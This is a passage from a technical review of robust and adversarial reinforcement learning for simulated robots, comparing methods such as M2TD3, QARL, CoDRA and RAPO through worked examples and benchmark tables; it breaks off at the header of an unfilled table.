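Tanabe, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, assume that the parameters are unknown but constant during each run. This suits mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly from one another, or an arm that ages too slowly for the change to matter within a run. Their method, M2TD3, extends the ordinary algorithm TD3 by giving its critic the parameters $\psi$ as an extra input:

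$$Q(s,a,\psi)=r_\psi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\,Q\big(s',\pi(s'),\psi\big)$$

The same $\psi$ appears on both sides, so the critic estimates the return in one unchanging environment. Training repeats four steps:

1. Before each run, draw parameters and keep them until the run ends. The draws are uniform for the first 100,000 steps, then concentrate around five candidates for the worst parameters.
2. Train the critic on the recorded steps, each stored with its parameters.
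3. Use the critic to find which candidate gives the lowest return. Change the policy to raise that return, and change the candidate to lower it.
4. Replace any candidate that is too close to another or is rarely the worst.

In step 3, the policy and the candidate each take a small step at the same time. Tanabe and colleagues contrast this with RARL's alternating training, using the function $y^2-x^2+\alpha xy$, where one player picks $x$ to maximize it and the other picks $y$ to minimize it. The solution is $x=y=0$. If the players take turns choosing their best replies, each round multiplies their distance from the solution by $\alpha^2/4$, so they move away from it whenever $\alpha$ exceeds 2. If they take small simultaneous steps, they spiral in toward it.

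Tanabe and colleagues came close to directly testing the effect of per-step changes when they compared their method with an older one, M3DDPG. M3DDPG's critic replaces the last term of the equation with $\min_{\psi'}Q(s',\pi(s'),\psi')$, so the adversary chooses new parameters at every step. For the comparison, they used a version of their method built on DDPG, the algorithm underlying M3DDPG, and tested the trained policies on grids of environments whose parameters stayed fixed. Their version had the better worst case on 17 of 19 tasks and the better average on 18. On HalfCheetah with unknown friction, it averaged 3,500 with a worst case of 2,240, while M3DDPG averaged 1,010 with a worst case of −130.

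Preparing for impossible changes therefore seems to have lowered performance even in the worst of the possible environments. Tanabe and colleagues attribute the lower performance to M3DDPG's unnecessarily strong adversary. M2TD3's use of five candidates may also explain part of its advantage. On an inverted pendulum with unknown pole mass, its worst-case return was 822 with five candidates and 577 with one, though both figures varied considerably between training runs.

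M2TD3 doesn't always find the minimax policy, the one with the best worst-case return. When Tanabe and colleagues narrowed HalfCheetah's friction range from 0.1–4.0 to 0.1–3.0, domain randomization beat M2TD3 on both average return (8,110 against 6,000) and worst-case return (6,760 against 5,270). They suggest that when returns vary little across a small parameter range, maximizing the average is an easier way to get a good worst case.

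### A limit on change per step

Zouitine and colleagues' time-constrained robust decision process lies between constant parameters and parameters that jump freely. The adversary can change the parameters at every step, but only by a distance of at most $L$:

$$\psi_t=\psi_{t-1}+b_t,\qquad \|b_t\|\le L$$

The adversary's options now depend on the current parameters, so the physical state alone is not enough to predict future returns. Zouitine and colleagues enlarge the state to the pair $(s,\psi)$ and treat the change $b$ as the adversary's action. The robust update becomes

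$$V_{n+1}(s,\psi)=\max_a\min_{\|b\|\le L}\mathbb E\big[r(s,a)+\gamma V_n(s',\psi+b)\big]$$

where the new parameters $\psi+b$ determine the probabilities of $s'$. They prove that this update converges to a single answer without rectangularity, provided the agent can observe $\psi$.

They rescale each parameter to run from 0 to 1 and train with $L=0.001$. Crossing one parameter's full range then takes at least 1,000 steps, which is an entire run. If one swing of the pendulum lasted 100 steps, the adversary could change the rod's length during that swing by at most 1 centimeter of its 10-centimeter range, which is far too slow to alternate between a long and a short rod.

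The method has three variants, which differ in what the protagonist observes:

- **Oracle-TC** observes the state and the true parameters. The convergence proof covers this variant, but a real robot may have no way to measure the parameters.
- **Stacked-TC** observes the current state, the previous state and the previous action. A pendulum's response to a known torque says something about its mass and length, though one step may not be enough to determine both.
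- **Vanilla TC** observes only the current state, like an ordinary policy.

For the last two, there may be no best policy that depends only on what the protagonist observes. Zouitine and colleagues instead prove a limit on how fast a policy's worst-case value can change as the environment drifts, but the limit is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and their discount factor of 0.99, no return can exceed 100. If each step of drift changes the transition probabilities by a total of 0.001, the theorem allows the value to change by up to 9.9 per step. After 11 steps the allowed change exceeds 100, so the limit no longer constrains the value.

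### Average and worst-case scores on five robots

Zouitine and colleagues tested the methods on five MuJoCo tasks, each with three uncertain parameters, such as friction, torso mass and thigh mass. They trained every method for five million steps with ten random seeds. For the static tests, they took ten values from each parameter's range and ran the trained policies in all 1,000 combinations, holding the parameters fixed during each run. The average score is the mean return over this grid, and the worst-case score is the lowest.

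To combine the robots, they rescaled each return $v$ so that ordinary TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1:

$$\frac{v-v_{\text{TD3}}}{|v_{\text{M2TD3}}-v_{\text{TD3}}|}$$

The table gives means over the five robots. The ± figures are standard deviations between seeds, also averaged over the robots.

| Training | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TD3 | 0 ± 0.68 | 0 ± 0.60 |
| RARL | −0.30 ± 0.71 | 0.33 ± 0.73 |
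| Domain randomization | 1.68 ± 0.72 | 0.52 ± 1.16 |
| M2TD3 | 1 ± 0.59 | 1 ± 1.01 |
| Time-constrained RARL | 1.53 ± 0.64 | 0.92 ± 1.29 |
| Time-constrained M2TD3 | 2.91 ± 0.73 | 1.02 ± 0.68 |
| The same, Stacked-TC | 2.23 ± 0.63 | 0.58 ± 0.85 |
| The same, Oracle-TC | 3.12 ± 0.45 | 0.39 ± 0.97 |

Time-constrained M2TD3 has by far the best average among the methods that see only the current state, and its worst case matches M2TD3's. The differences in the worst-case column are too small compared with the spread between seeds to rank the methods.

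The rescaling adds to the uncertainty. On HumanoidStandup, in which a simulated human gets up from the floor, M2TD3's worst-case return exceeded TD3's by 7,324. That gap is one unit on the scale, but it is less than a third of the standard deviation of M2TD3's own returns between seeds, which was 24,317. Stacked-TC seems worse than the vanilla variant because of this task. Over the other four robots, Stacked-TC has the higher average, 3.14 against 2.82.

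The unscaled returns show how much the results depend on the robot. Each cell gives the average, then the worst case.

| Robot | Ordinary TD3 | Domain randomization | M2TD3 | Time-constrained M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,600 / −124 | 7,501 / 20 | 5,577 / 2,323 | 7,367 / −271 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,351 / −546 | 6,170 / 2,211 | 4,001 / 2,032 | 8,468 / 3,287 |
| Hopper | 733 / 69 | 1,688 / 245 | 1,193 / 274 | 2,757 / 333 |
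| HumanoidStandup | 100,533 / 64,577 | 110,940 / 64,887 | 109,598 / 71,901 | 130,305 / 73,428 |
| Walker | 2,965 / 114 | 4,611 / 1,318 | 4,311 / 2,214 | 5,071 / 2,604 |

On HalfCheetah, time-constrained M2TD3 more than doubled M2TD3's average and also had a better worst case, so good worst-case performance there did not require M2TD3's low average. On Ant, M2TD3's average was 24% lower than the time-constrained version's, but its worst case was better, at 2,323. The time-constrained version's worst case was no better than ordinary TD3's. A designer who needs an Ant that works with every combination of leg and torso masses would therefore choose M2TD3.

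### What the time limit contributed

These results do not show that the limit on change per step produced the gains. M2TD3's critic already assumes constant parameters, so M2TD3 is a poor example of an adversary that can change parameters by any amount at each step, although Zouitine and colleagues classify it that way in their benchmark paper. The time-constrained version also changes the adversary's design, replacing the five candidates with a neural network that takes the state, action and current parameters as input and outputs new parameters.

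With such a small $L$, the parameters hardly change during a run. If training runs start from random parameters, as the tests with scripted changes do, time-constrained training is close to domain randomization. The RARL results fit this explanation, since time-constrained RARL's average and worst-case results were within one standard deviation of domain randomization's on every robot.

Time-constrained M2TD3 had a clearly higher average than domain randomization on HalfCheetah and Hopper, even though domain randomization maximizes that average directly. One possible reason is that M2TD3's critic receives the physical parameters as input, so it can separate the effect of a poor action from that of unfavorable parameters. The critic used in domain randomization doesn't receive them and has to average over their possible values. Neither paper tests this explanation by training domain randomization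 with a critic that receives the parameters.

Imperfect training also affects the Oracle-TC results. A policy that sees the parameters can ignore them, so seeing them cannot lower the best achievable return in any fixed environment. Yet on Walker, the Oracle-TC version of M2TD3 had a worst-case return of 711, compared with 2,604 for the version that doesn't see the parameters.

### Comparisons by other groups

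The 2024 experiments partly repeat the 2022 ones. Zouitine and colleagues used the same parameter ranges, number of training steps and size of grid as Tanabe and colleagues had used for their three-parameter tasks, and they ran the original M2TD3 code. Neither M2TD3 nor domain randomization was their own method, so they had little reason to favor one over the other. Tanabe and colleagues had reported these averages and worst cases:

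| Robot | RARL | Domain randomization | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −1,310 / −2,380 | 3,620 / −320 | 2,660 / 100 |
| HalfCheetah | −210 / −810 | 5,540 / 1,090 | 3,790 / 930 |
| Hopper | 470 / 164 | 1,500 / 210 | 850 / 284 |
| HumanoidStandup | 87,000 / 55,400 | 104,000 / 54,100 | 109,000 / 62,000 |
| Walker | 210 / 0 | 4,480 / 1,320 | 4,270 / 1,940 |

In both papers, domain randomization had the higher average on Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, and M2TD3 had the higher worst case on every robot except HalfCheetah. Some of these differences are smaller than the spread between seeds, but the agreement between the papers makes the pattern more believable. M2TD3 usually improves the worst case somewhat and lowers the average, but on HalfCheetah its average was much lower in both papers and its worst case was no better, which suggests that training failed.

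RARL had a lower average return than domain randomization on all five robots in both papers. In the 2022 tests, RARL's adversary set physical parameters instead of applying forces, so the result is for an adapted version of the original method. The returns were less consistent between the papers than the ranking was. M2TD3's average on Ant was about twice as high in 2024 as in 2022, with no explanation in either paper.

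Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *Robust Gymnasium*, a broader benchmark of more than 60 tasks with disturbances to observations, actions and environments, because researchers often test robust methods in one-off environments that may suit their own algorithm. It does not settle the ranking, because they ran several standard and robust algorithms but not RARL, M2TD3 or domain randomization. OMPO, one of the robust methods they tested, lost much of its performance when gravity and wind varied on Ant or when Hopper's body changed shape. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes this benchmark and the one by Zouitine and colleagues as young and not yet widely adopted.

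### When slow change is the wrong assumption

Slow drift is a reasonable model of a wearing joint or an emptying fuel tank, but not of a robot that steps from carpet onto ice, picks up a heavy box or loses a motor, since each of these changes a parameter by a large amount in a single step. Training with a small $L$ does not expose the policy to such jumps. Raising $L$ enough to allow them would bring back the pendulum problem, because the adversary could then make a large change at every step. Limiting the number of jumps in a run might model rare, sudden events better.

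Zouitine and colleagues did test faster change, using random drift with $L=0.1$, a hundred times the training limit. On four of the five robots, either the vanilla or the Stacked-TC variant beat every method trained without such a limit. But the drift was random rather than chosen to be harmful, so the test gives little evidence about performance under the worst sudden change.

They also trained a new adversary against each finished policy, but limited it to $L=0.001$. This test was much milder than the static grid. Time-constrained M2TD3 scored 7,181 on Ant, close to its grid average of 7,367 and far above its grid minimum of −271. An adversary this slow probably cannot reach the worst combination of masses from most starting points, so a high score against it does not mean the policy works throughout the uncertainty set.

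The method also needs a simulator whose parameters the designer knows and can set. Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge that some disturbances are hard to describe with parameters and that robustness may decline outside the chosen ranges.

### Learning which environment is real

If the parameters never change, the protagonist can learn about them and become less cautious. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, study an adversary that chooses one environment and never changes it. The uncertainty set can link transition probabilities in any way, as when the same genetic factors affect a patient's response at several stages of a disease. The protagonist can use its whole history to choose actions, and it tries to maximize the average reward per step over an unlimited time.

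They prove that some ordinary learning algorithms are minimax policies in this setting. The proof requires that the algorithm's total shortfall, compared with the best policy for the true environment, grow more slowly than time whichever environment in the set is the true one, so that the shortfall per step shrinks to zero.

Suppose the floor-crossing robot faces the same floor repeatedly, and that floor is either always dry or always icy. Standing still guarantees 0. A robot that tries a few steps and then chooses the best policy for that floor also averages 0 in the long run on ice, but its average approaches 100 per crossing on a dry floor. Both policies have the best possible worst-case average, but only standing still is over-conservative.

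The result requires that early mistakes do not permanently limit the reward the protagonist can get later, so it would not cover a robot that breaks when it falls. A policy can also do arbitrarily badly at first, while it is learning, and still have a good long-run average. Wang and Si therefore designed a policy that runs in increasingly long periods. It starts each period with the best response to the worst environment and continually tests whether the observations fit that environment. If they do not, it switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the period. However long the policy runs, its expected total reward never falls more than a fixed amount below the total it would get by earning the robust average at every step. The policies that Zouitine and colleagues trained cannot learn in this way, because even Stacked-TC uses information from only one earlier step.

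## Adversaries whose strength is adjusted during training

A limit on the adversary's force that suits a walking robot can be far too high for one still learning to stand. A low limit lets the robot learn but leaves the finished policy unprepared for stronger forces. The limits on the speed of change that Zouitine and colleagues use don't solve this problem, because they stay the same throughout training. Several newer methods vary the adversary's strength as training proceeds or from one state to the next.

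If the restraint on the adversary disappears by the end of training, the final game and its minimax policy are unchanged, so any improvement comes from better training. A permanent restraint changes the objective, and the protagonist may do better on average only because it prepares for milder disturbances.

### A random adversary that becomes rational

Quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), the method of Reddi and colleagues, keeps the adversary's force limit fixed and varies how well the adversary chooses its actions. It uses a concept from game theory called quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses better actions more often but still makes mistakes, and allows for the other's mistakes. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player always chooses a best reply to the other.

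Let $J(s,b)$ be the return the protagonist can expect after the adversary applies push $b$ in state $s$. The adversary then chooses $b$ with probability

$$\nu(b\mid s)=\frac{e^{-J(s,b)/\tau}}{\sum_{b'}e^{-J(s,b')/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over all possible pushes, or becomes an integral if they are continuous. The temperature $\tau$ controls the adversary's rationality. Suppose one push leaves the protagonist with a return of 90 and another with 60. At a temperature of 100, the adversary picks the more harmful push 57% of the time. At 10 it does so 95% of the time, and at 1 practically always. As the temperature approaches zero, the game becomes the one RARL tries to solve.

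An adversary behaves this way if it gets a bonus for being unpredictable. QARL's adversary minimizes the protagonist's return minus the temperature $\tau$ times the entropy of its own policy, which measures how random its pushes are. Reddi and colleagues train both players with soft actor-critic (SAC) because this standard algorithm already includes an entropy bonus. Both networks also receive the temperature as an input, so a single adversary can play at many levels of skill.

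Each of the 200 rounds of training has four steps:

1. Draw several temperatures from a probability distribution.
2. Run both players at those temperatures and update the adversary.
3. Run them again and update the protagonist.
4. Move the distribution toward zero temperature, as far as two limits allow.

One limit restricts how far the temperatures can move in a single step. The other requires the protagonist's expected return at the new temperatures to stay at or above a threshold $\xi$, which blocks any step that would make the adversary too effective too soon. On a hopping task, Reddi and colleagues set $\xi$ to 5 and regard any return below that as catastrophically poor. The temperature fell while the return was above 5, and held steady or rose while it was below. The rule helps prevent collapse, but a policy can still lose a lot of performance before its return reaches the threshold.

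In theory the adversary starts out completely random, but in the experiments the temperature distribution started with a mean of 0.05 and had a target mean of 0.001. By the formula above, an adversary at a temperature of 0.05 already picks the worse of two pushes 88% of the time when their returns differ by only 0.1. The adversary may therefore do little harm early on largely because it has not yet learned which pushes do damage.

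Reddi and colleagues found that the size of each step toward a rational adversary also affects robustness. Very small steps reduced it because training ended before the adversary became rational, and large steps reduced it because the adversary's behavior changed too abruptly for the protagonist to adapt. QARL aims for the same final game as RARL, but if the curriculum stalls, the protagonist is trained only for an easier game.

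### Results on 15 tasks

Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with RARL and with three other ways of easing adversarial training. MixedNE-LD adds noise to the updates to help them escape poor solutions. Curriculum adversarial training (CAT) raises the adversary's force on a fixed schedule, from zero after a fifth of training to full strength after four fifths. The third, a force curriculum the team built as a direct comparison, applies QARL's threshold rule to the maximum force instead of the temperature. The table gives changes relative to SAC trained without an adversary, averaged over 15 simulated control tasks.

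| Training | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The paper measures robustness as the return without an adversary when properties such as mass and friction differ from their training values. Its meaning of "performance" is less clear. In the description of the tests, performance is the return against a new adversary trained to defeat the frozen protagonist. In discussing the results, however, the paper says the other methods suffer in nominal performance, which would mean the return without an adversary. The appendix plots both measures, but the summary table isn't labeled to show which one it averages.

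If RARL's −5.7% is a nominal return, RARL may have sacrificed some nominal performance to prepare for the worst case. If it is the return against a new adversary, RARL made the robots worse at handling adversaries, which is what it trained them to do. The worst-case objective cannot explain that loss, so training must have failed.

Under either reading, QARL's result suggests that the training process makes the difference. RARL, the force curriculum and QARL are all meant to end with a rational adversary at full force, but only QARL improved on ordinary SAC in both columns. Results for each task would be stronger evidence, because an average of percentage changes can hide tasks where QARL did worse, and a task where SAC scored poorly can contribute a very large percentage.

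The force curriculum's poor performance is surprising because starting with gentle pushes seems as sensible as starting with badly aimed ones. Early training with almost no force closely resembles ordinary training, so the protagonist may settle into a way of moving that fails once the force rises, whereas QARL's protagonist meets strong pushes from the beginning. Reddi and colleagues do not test this explanation.

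RARL and MixedNE-LD did particularly poorly on a task in which a cart must swing up a pole and is rewarded only when the pole is nearly upright. An adversary can easily keep an untrained protagonist from ever earning that reward, so the protagonist has nothing to learn from. A curriculum is most useful in such cases.

QARL still requires choosing an adversary budget. Reddi and colleagues set the maximum force separately for each type of task and kept it small where larger forces made the protagonist's policy collapse completely. They also had to choose $\xi$ for each type of task.

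### Crossing a windy maze

In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze to a goal. At each step, it earned more reward the closer it was to the goal and the more upright it stood. In one part of the maze, the adversary could blow wind across the robot's path, with the force spread over its whole body.

RARL's robot settled on a poor policy and did not solve the maze, while QARL's robot learned to anchor one leg to the ground and use the other three to move toward the goal. Both robots faced the same maximum wind in training, so optimizing for the worst case did not make failure unavoidable.

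Reddi and colleagues then tested the finished policies in winds up to four times as strong as in training. QARL's robot withstood all of them. Among the other methods, only the force curriculum sometimes completed the task. It therefore did better here than its averages over the 15 tasks suggest, but one maze is too little evidence to determine which curriculum is better in general.

*Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same curriculum to obstacles that move like opponents. Its navigation policies were robust in randomized mazes not used in training, and the team also used the method on a simulated Unitree GO1, a commercial four-legged robot.

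### Making the adversary pay for its force

In *Taming the Adversary*, Taeho Lee and Donghwan Lee restrain the adversary throughout training instead of only at the start, using a method called cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA). As in the linear control problems, the protagonist minimizes a cost. Let $C$ be the expected total cost of a run and $E$ the expected disturbance energy, which is the sum of the adversary's squared forces. Later steps count for less in both. RARL's adversary maximizes $C$, while CoDRA's maximizes $C/E$.

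Taking the logarithm shows what this does to the adversary's training. Since $\ln(C/E)=\ln C-\ln E$, the gradient with respect to the adversary's parameters $\phi$ is

$$\nabla_\phi\ln\frac{C}{E}=\frac{\nabla_\phi C}{C}-\frac{\nabla_\phi E}{E}$$

The adversary gains from a change only if the change raises the cost by a larger percentage than it raises the energy. Making every push 1% stronger adds about 2% to the energy, so this helps the adversary only if the cost rises by more than that.

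Suppose the current attack causes a cost of 10 with an energy of 4, a cost-to-energy ratio of 2.5. Doubling every push raises the energy to 16. If the cost rises to 30, RARL's adversary would double its pushes, but CoDRA's would not, because the ratio falls to 1.9. If the stronger pushes knock the pole over and the cost rises to 60, CoDRA's adversary would also double its pushes, because the ratio rises to 3.75.

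Multiplying the gradient by $C$ does not change its direction and gives $\nabla_\phi C-(C/E)\nabla_\phi E$, which is the update of an adversary penalized by $C/E$ for each unit of energy. In the linear game the designer had to choose this penalty in advance, whereas CoDRA sets it to the current average cost per unit of energy. The protagonist's update keeps its direction and changes only in size, so the penalty affects the protagonist only through the disturbances it meets.

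The ratio $C/E$ grows without limit as the adversary's force shrinks to zero, because a pendulum that starts slightly off balance incurs some cost even when nobody pushes it. The actual algorithm adds 1 to each denominator in the gradient to avoid dividing by numbers near zero. When its estimates of $C$ and $E$ are positive, the adversary in effect maximizes $(C+1)/(E+1)$, which stays finite without a push. Adding 1 therefore also helps determine how hard the adversary pushes.

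The ratio resembles the worst-case energy gain in H-infinity control. However, CoDRA measures it only for the adversary it has trained, which may not be the most harmful one, so the guarantees of H-infinity control do not carry over. Lee and Lee describe the connection as motivation and leave formal guarantees to future work.

### One pendulum and two

Lee and Lee tested CoDRA on a cart that balances a single pole and on a harder task with a second pole on top of the first. Only the double-pendulum task ends a run with a penalty if the poles fall. The adversary could push the single pole with a force of up to 2.5 and the upper of the two poles with up to 5. They trained every method with 20 random seeds, then removed the adversary and measured the cost under a constant sideways force or with changed masses.

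They also trained a policy against random forces instead of an adversary, a comparison missing from the original RARL experiments. The table shows CoDRA's cost on the double pendulum and the lowest cost among the six other methods.

| Constant force | CoDRA | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

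At a force of 4, the pendulum fell in 8% of runs with CoDRA and in 54% to 100% with the five main alternatives. At a force of 6, beyond the training limit, it fell in 78% of runs with CoDRA. Without any force, CoDRA's cost was about a thirtieth of ordinary training's. Like RARL's gains in undisturbed tests, this difference mostly shows how far the baseline was from the best nominal policy.

Lee and Lee then halved or doubled the mass of each pole, which gave nine combinations including the original masses. CoDRA had the lowest cost in eight of them. The exception was a light lower pole with a heavy upper one, where its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for training with an adversary that occasionally replaces the protagonist's action. Averaged over all nine, CoDRA's advantage over random forces was too small to distinguish from chance.

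CoDRA had no clear advantage on the single pendulum. In the next table, the mass column gives the cost for the worst of 15 combinations of pole and cart mass. Lower costs are better throughout.

| Training | No force | Force of 6 | Worst masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Domain randomization | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Occasional replaced actions | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
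| Blended actions | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

CoDRA's mean cost without a force was three times that of ordinary training, but the standard deviation between seeds was 3.92, twice the mean. A few failed training runs could account for the difference. Lee and Lee suggest that CoDRA helps most where an unrestrained adversary would do the most damage to training, and that on the single pendulum the protagonist recovers easily anyway. The ratio may also suit the double pendulum because a fall there makes the cost jump, which rewards the adversary for pushing hard when balance is most fragile.

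On the double pendulum, training with random forces beat training with RARL's learned adversary at every force up to 2 and for eight of the nine mass combinations. Much of RARL's benefit on that task therefore seems to come from applying any force during training, although CoDRA's lower costs under force show that a learned adversary can provide a further benefit.

Unlike QARL, CoDRA changes the final objective. Its adversary is trained to do the most damage per unit of energy and may use much less force than its limit allows, so even a perfectly trained protagonist may not be the minimax policy for that limit.

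### Choosing the attack strength in each state

QARL and CoDRA set the adversary's overall strength, but the same disturbance can be harmless in one state and fatal in another. A robot on open ground can recover from a misleading sensor reading that would send it off a narrow bridge. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses the adversary's strength separately in each state.

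Their rule compares three returns for each state and action. $Q_{\text{nom}}$ is the best return achievable without an attack, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the best achievable under the most harmful attack in the uncertainty set, and $Q_{\text{att}}$ is the best achievable under the attack in question. In each case, the policy may adapt fully to the conditions. An attack preserves a fraction $\alpha$ of the reward if, for every state and action,

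$$Q_{\text{att}}\ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q_{\text{nom}}-Q_{\text{worst}})$$

With $\alpha=0$ the adversary may use its whole uncertainty set, and with $\alpha=1$ it may do no harm at all.

Here is an invented example with $\alpha=0.6$. The middle columns give the best achievable return under attacks of increasing strength, up to 0.3.

| Place | No attack | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Lowest allowed | Strongest attack |
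|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 100 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 90 | 96 | 0.2 |
| Narrow bridge | 100 | 90 | 30 | −40 | −50 | 40 | 0.05 |

On the bridge, the gap between no attack and the worst attack is 150 points. Preserving 60% of that gap requires an achievable return of at least 40, and only 0.05 of the listed strengths meets this requirement. On open ground, the adversary can be four times as strong. Because the rule preserves a share of the gap, it would still allow a loss of up to 60 points on the bridge, compared with only 4 on open ground. A task can therefore remain solvable while its achievable return falls substantially.

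### How the rule changes the preferred route

The rule also changes which policy is best. Suppose that the robot can reach its goal by the bridge, with a nominal return of 100 and a worst case of −50, or by a detour, with a nominal return of 80 and a worst case of 40. The minimax choice is the detour. If the adversary pushes each route down to its lowest allowed return, the robot compares the weighted averages

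$$\alpha\,Q_{\text{nom}}+(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{worst}}$$

With $\alpha=0.6$, the detour scores 64 and the bridge 40. With $\alpha=0.9$, the bridge scores 85 and the detour 76. The choice changes at $\alpha \approx 0.82$. In general, the robot takes the safer route when its advantage in the worst case is more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times its nominal disadvantage. The comparison is approximate because the adversary cannot always lower the return to the limit.

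An extremely large uncertainty set makes the robot less cautious, the reverse of its usual effect. If the strongest attack lowers the return to −50 on either route, the second term is the same for both, and the bridge scores higher for every $\alpha$ above zero. Schott and colleagues prove that when the worst attack destroys the reward equally everywhere, the best policy under reward-preserving attacks is also the best nominal policy. The protagonist can still learn to recover from disturbances on its chosen route, but it has no reason to choose a safer one. The designer therefore still has to pick an uncertainty set that distinguishes dangerous places from safe ones.

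Schott and colleagues illustrate the effect in a grid world with one rewarding goal and several cells that end the run with a penalty. Solving the ordinary worst case exactly, with a fairly large uncertainty set, produced an agent that avoided the path to the goal. With $\alpha=0.3$, the agent reached the goal. Since the first solution was exact, its excessive caution came from the objective. Reward-preserving attacks correct this by changing the final objective to give nominal performance some weight, much as Nie and colleagues do when they combine an ordinary critic with a worst-case one.

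### Attacks on a runner's sensors

The theory covers attacks on both the environment and the agent's observations, but Schott and colleagues tested only attacks on observations. They took a HalfCheetah policy trained for 20 million steps and trained it for another 30 million while the adversary altered its sensor readings. They used a critic network to identify the most harmful change to the readings and the reward-preserving rule to set its size.

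With a neural network, nobody can compute the best achievable returns that the rule requires. The method instead uses estimated returns for a reference policy, which is a slightly delayed copy of the protagonist. The adversary's permitted strength therefore changes as the protagonist learns, so this method also changes the path that training takes.

At each step, the method checks 40 candidate strengths and finds the largest one that satisfies the rule. It then draws the actual strength at random, with an average of about a fifth of this value and a 1% chance of exceeding it. Most attacks are therefore much milder than the rule permits.

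A policy trained at one fixed attack strength did well at that strength but poorly at much weaker or stronger ones. Drawing the strength uniformly at random gave broader protection. Policies trained with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 did well over the full range of test strengths, and 0.6 was best. In the main test, the policy trained with $\alpha=0.6$ earned higher returns than the one trained with uniform draws, both under attack and with undisturbed sensors. In further tests with other kinds of attack, specialized policies sometimes did slightly better at particular strengths.

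The experiment used one robot and three random seeds. Schott and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the limits on attack strength by searching over many settings, so another task might need different values. The results support adapting attack strength to the state, but they do not show whether the same rule works for pushes or changes in mass.

### Replacing the opponent with a single number

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) presents RAPO, a method that limits how far the probabilities of the next state may move from those in the training simulator, without training an opponent to choose disturbances. RAPO measures this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

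Let $\hat p$ be the simulator's distribution over next states, $V$ the value of the next state and $\varepsilon$ the budget. Finding the worst distribution within the budget seems to require a search over every possible distribution. A standard result in optimization, called duality, turns it into a search over one number, $\eta$:

$$\min_{D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_p[V]=\max_{\eta>0}\Big\{-\frac1\eta\log\mathbb E_{\hat p}\big[e^{-\eta V}\big]-\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}\Big\}$$

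The worst distribution gives each next state a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{-\eta V}$. These are the same kind of exponential weights as in QARL, with $1/\eta$ as the temperature.

Suppose a step leads to a fall, worth 0, with probability 10% and otherwise to a safe state, worth 100. The expected value is 90. With a budget of 0.044, the adversary can double the chance of a fall, which lowers the expected value to 80. The best $\eta$ is then 0.0081, and substituting it into the right-hand side also gives 80. The adversary would need a budget of 2.3 to make a fall certain.

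If $\eta$ is wrong, the formula always gives too low a value. In the example, half the best $\eta$ gives 77 and twice the best gives 76. Errors in $\eta$ therefore make the protagonist more cautious than the budget requires, whereas a badly trained opponent makes its policy seem more robust than it is. Small errors in $\eta$ have little effect because the curve is flat at its maximum. RAPO trains a network to predict $\eta$ for each state, then corrects the prediction to stay within the budget.

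A simulator without randomness has only one possible next state for each action, so there is nothing to reweight. RAPO therefore runs several simulators with different physical parameters and changes how often the protagonist learns from each one. If $\rho_k$ is the original probability of using simulator $k$ and $h_k$ is the policy's estimated value there, the new probability is proportional to $\rho_k e^{-\beta h_k}$. With $\beta=0$ this is domain randomization. As $\beta$ grows, training concentrates on the simulators where the policy does worst, and a separate KL budget limits this concentration. Unlike EPOpt, RAPO still learns from the easier cases.

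### What the budget can cost

Kim and Sreenath prove that the gap between a policy's nominal return and its worst-case return grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. In the falling example, the adversary needs a budget of 0.044 to cause a loss of 10 points, and about three and a half times as much to cause a loss of 20.

This also limits how much nominal return the minimax policy can lose. Its nominal return is at least its worst-case return, which is at least the worst-case return of the best nominal policy. That worst-case return is within a multiple of $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the best nominal return, so an exact minimax policy can lose no more than this in normal conditions, and any larger loss must come from training. The actual loss may be much smaller, as it was for the first small increases in robustness in the linear problem.

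RAPO changes RARL's objective by replacing the force limit with a KL budget. It also uses the formula, rather than an opponent, to find harmful next states. The uncertainty set is still rectangular, so harmful changes can accumulate over a run.

Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on a simulated walker, changing its mass, inertia, friction or motor strength one at a time. Within the training range of 0.8 to 1.2 times the standard value, RAPO performed about as well as PPO, a standard algorithm with no defense. Over the wider range of 0.5 to 1.5 times, its returns stayed high where PPO's collapsed. RARL was unstable and EPOpt was conservative. Removing either the predicted $\eta$ or the reweighting of simulators lowered robustness, and removing both lowered it most.

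Their other test used a simulated quadrotor carrying a load on a flexible cable. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kilograms and the cable was up to 0.5 meters long. The harder test doubled both maximums and the range of random forces. The errors in the table are distances between the load and its intended path.

| Training | Error, training range | Error, harder test | Crashes, harder test |
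|---|---|---|---|
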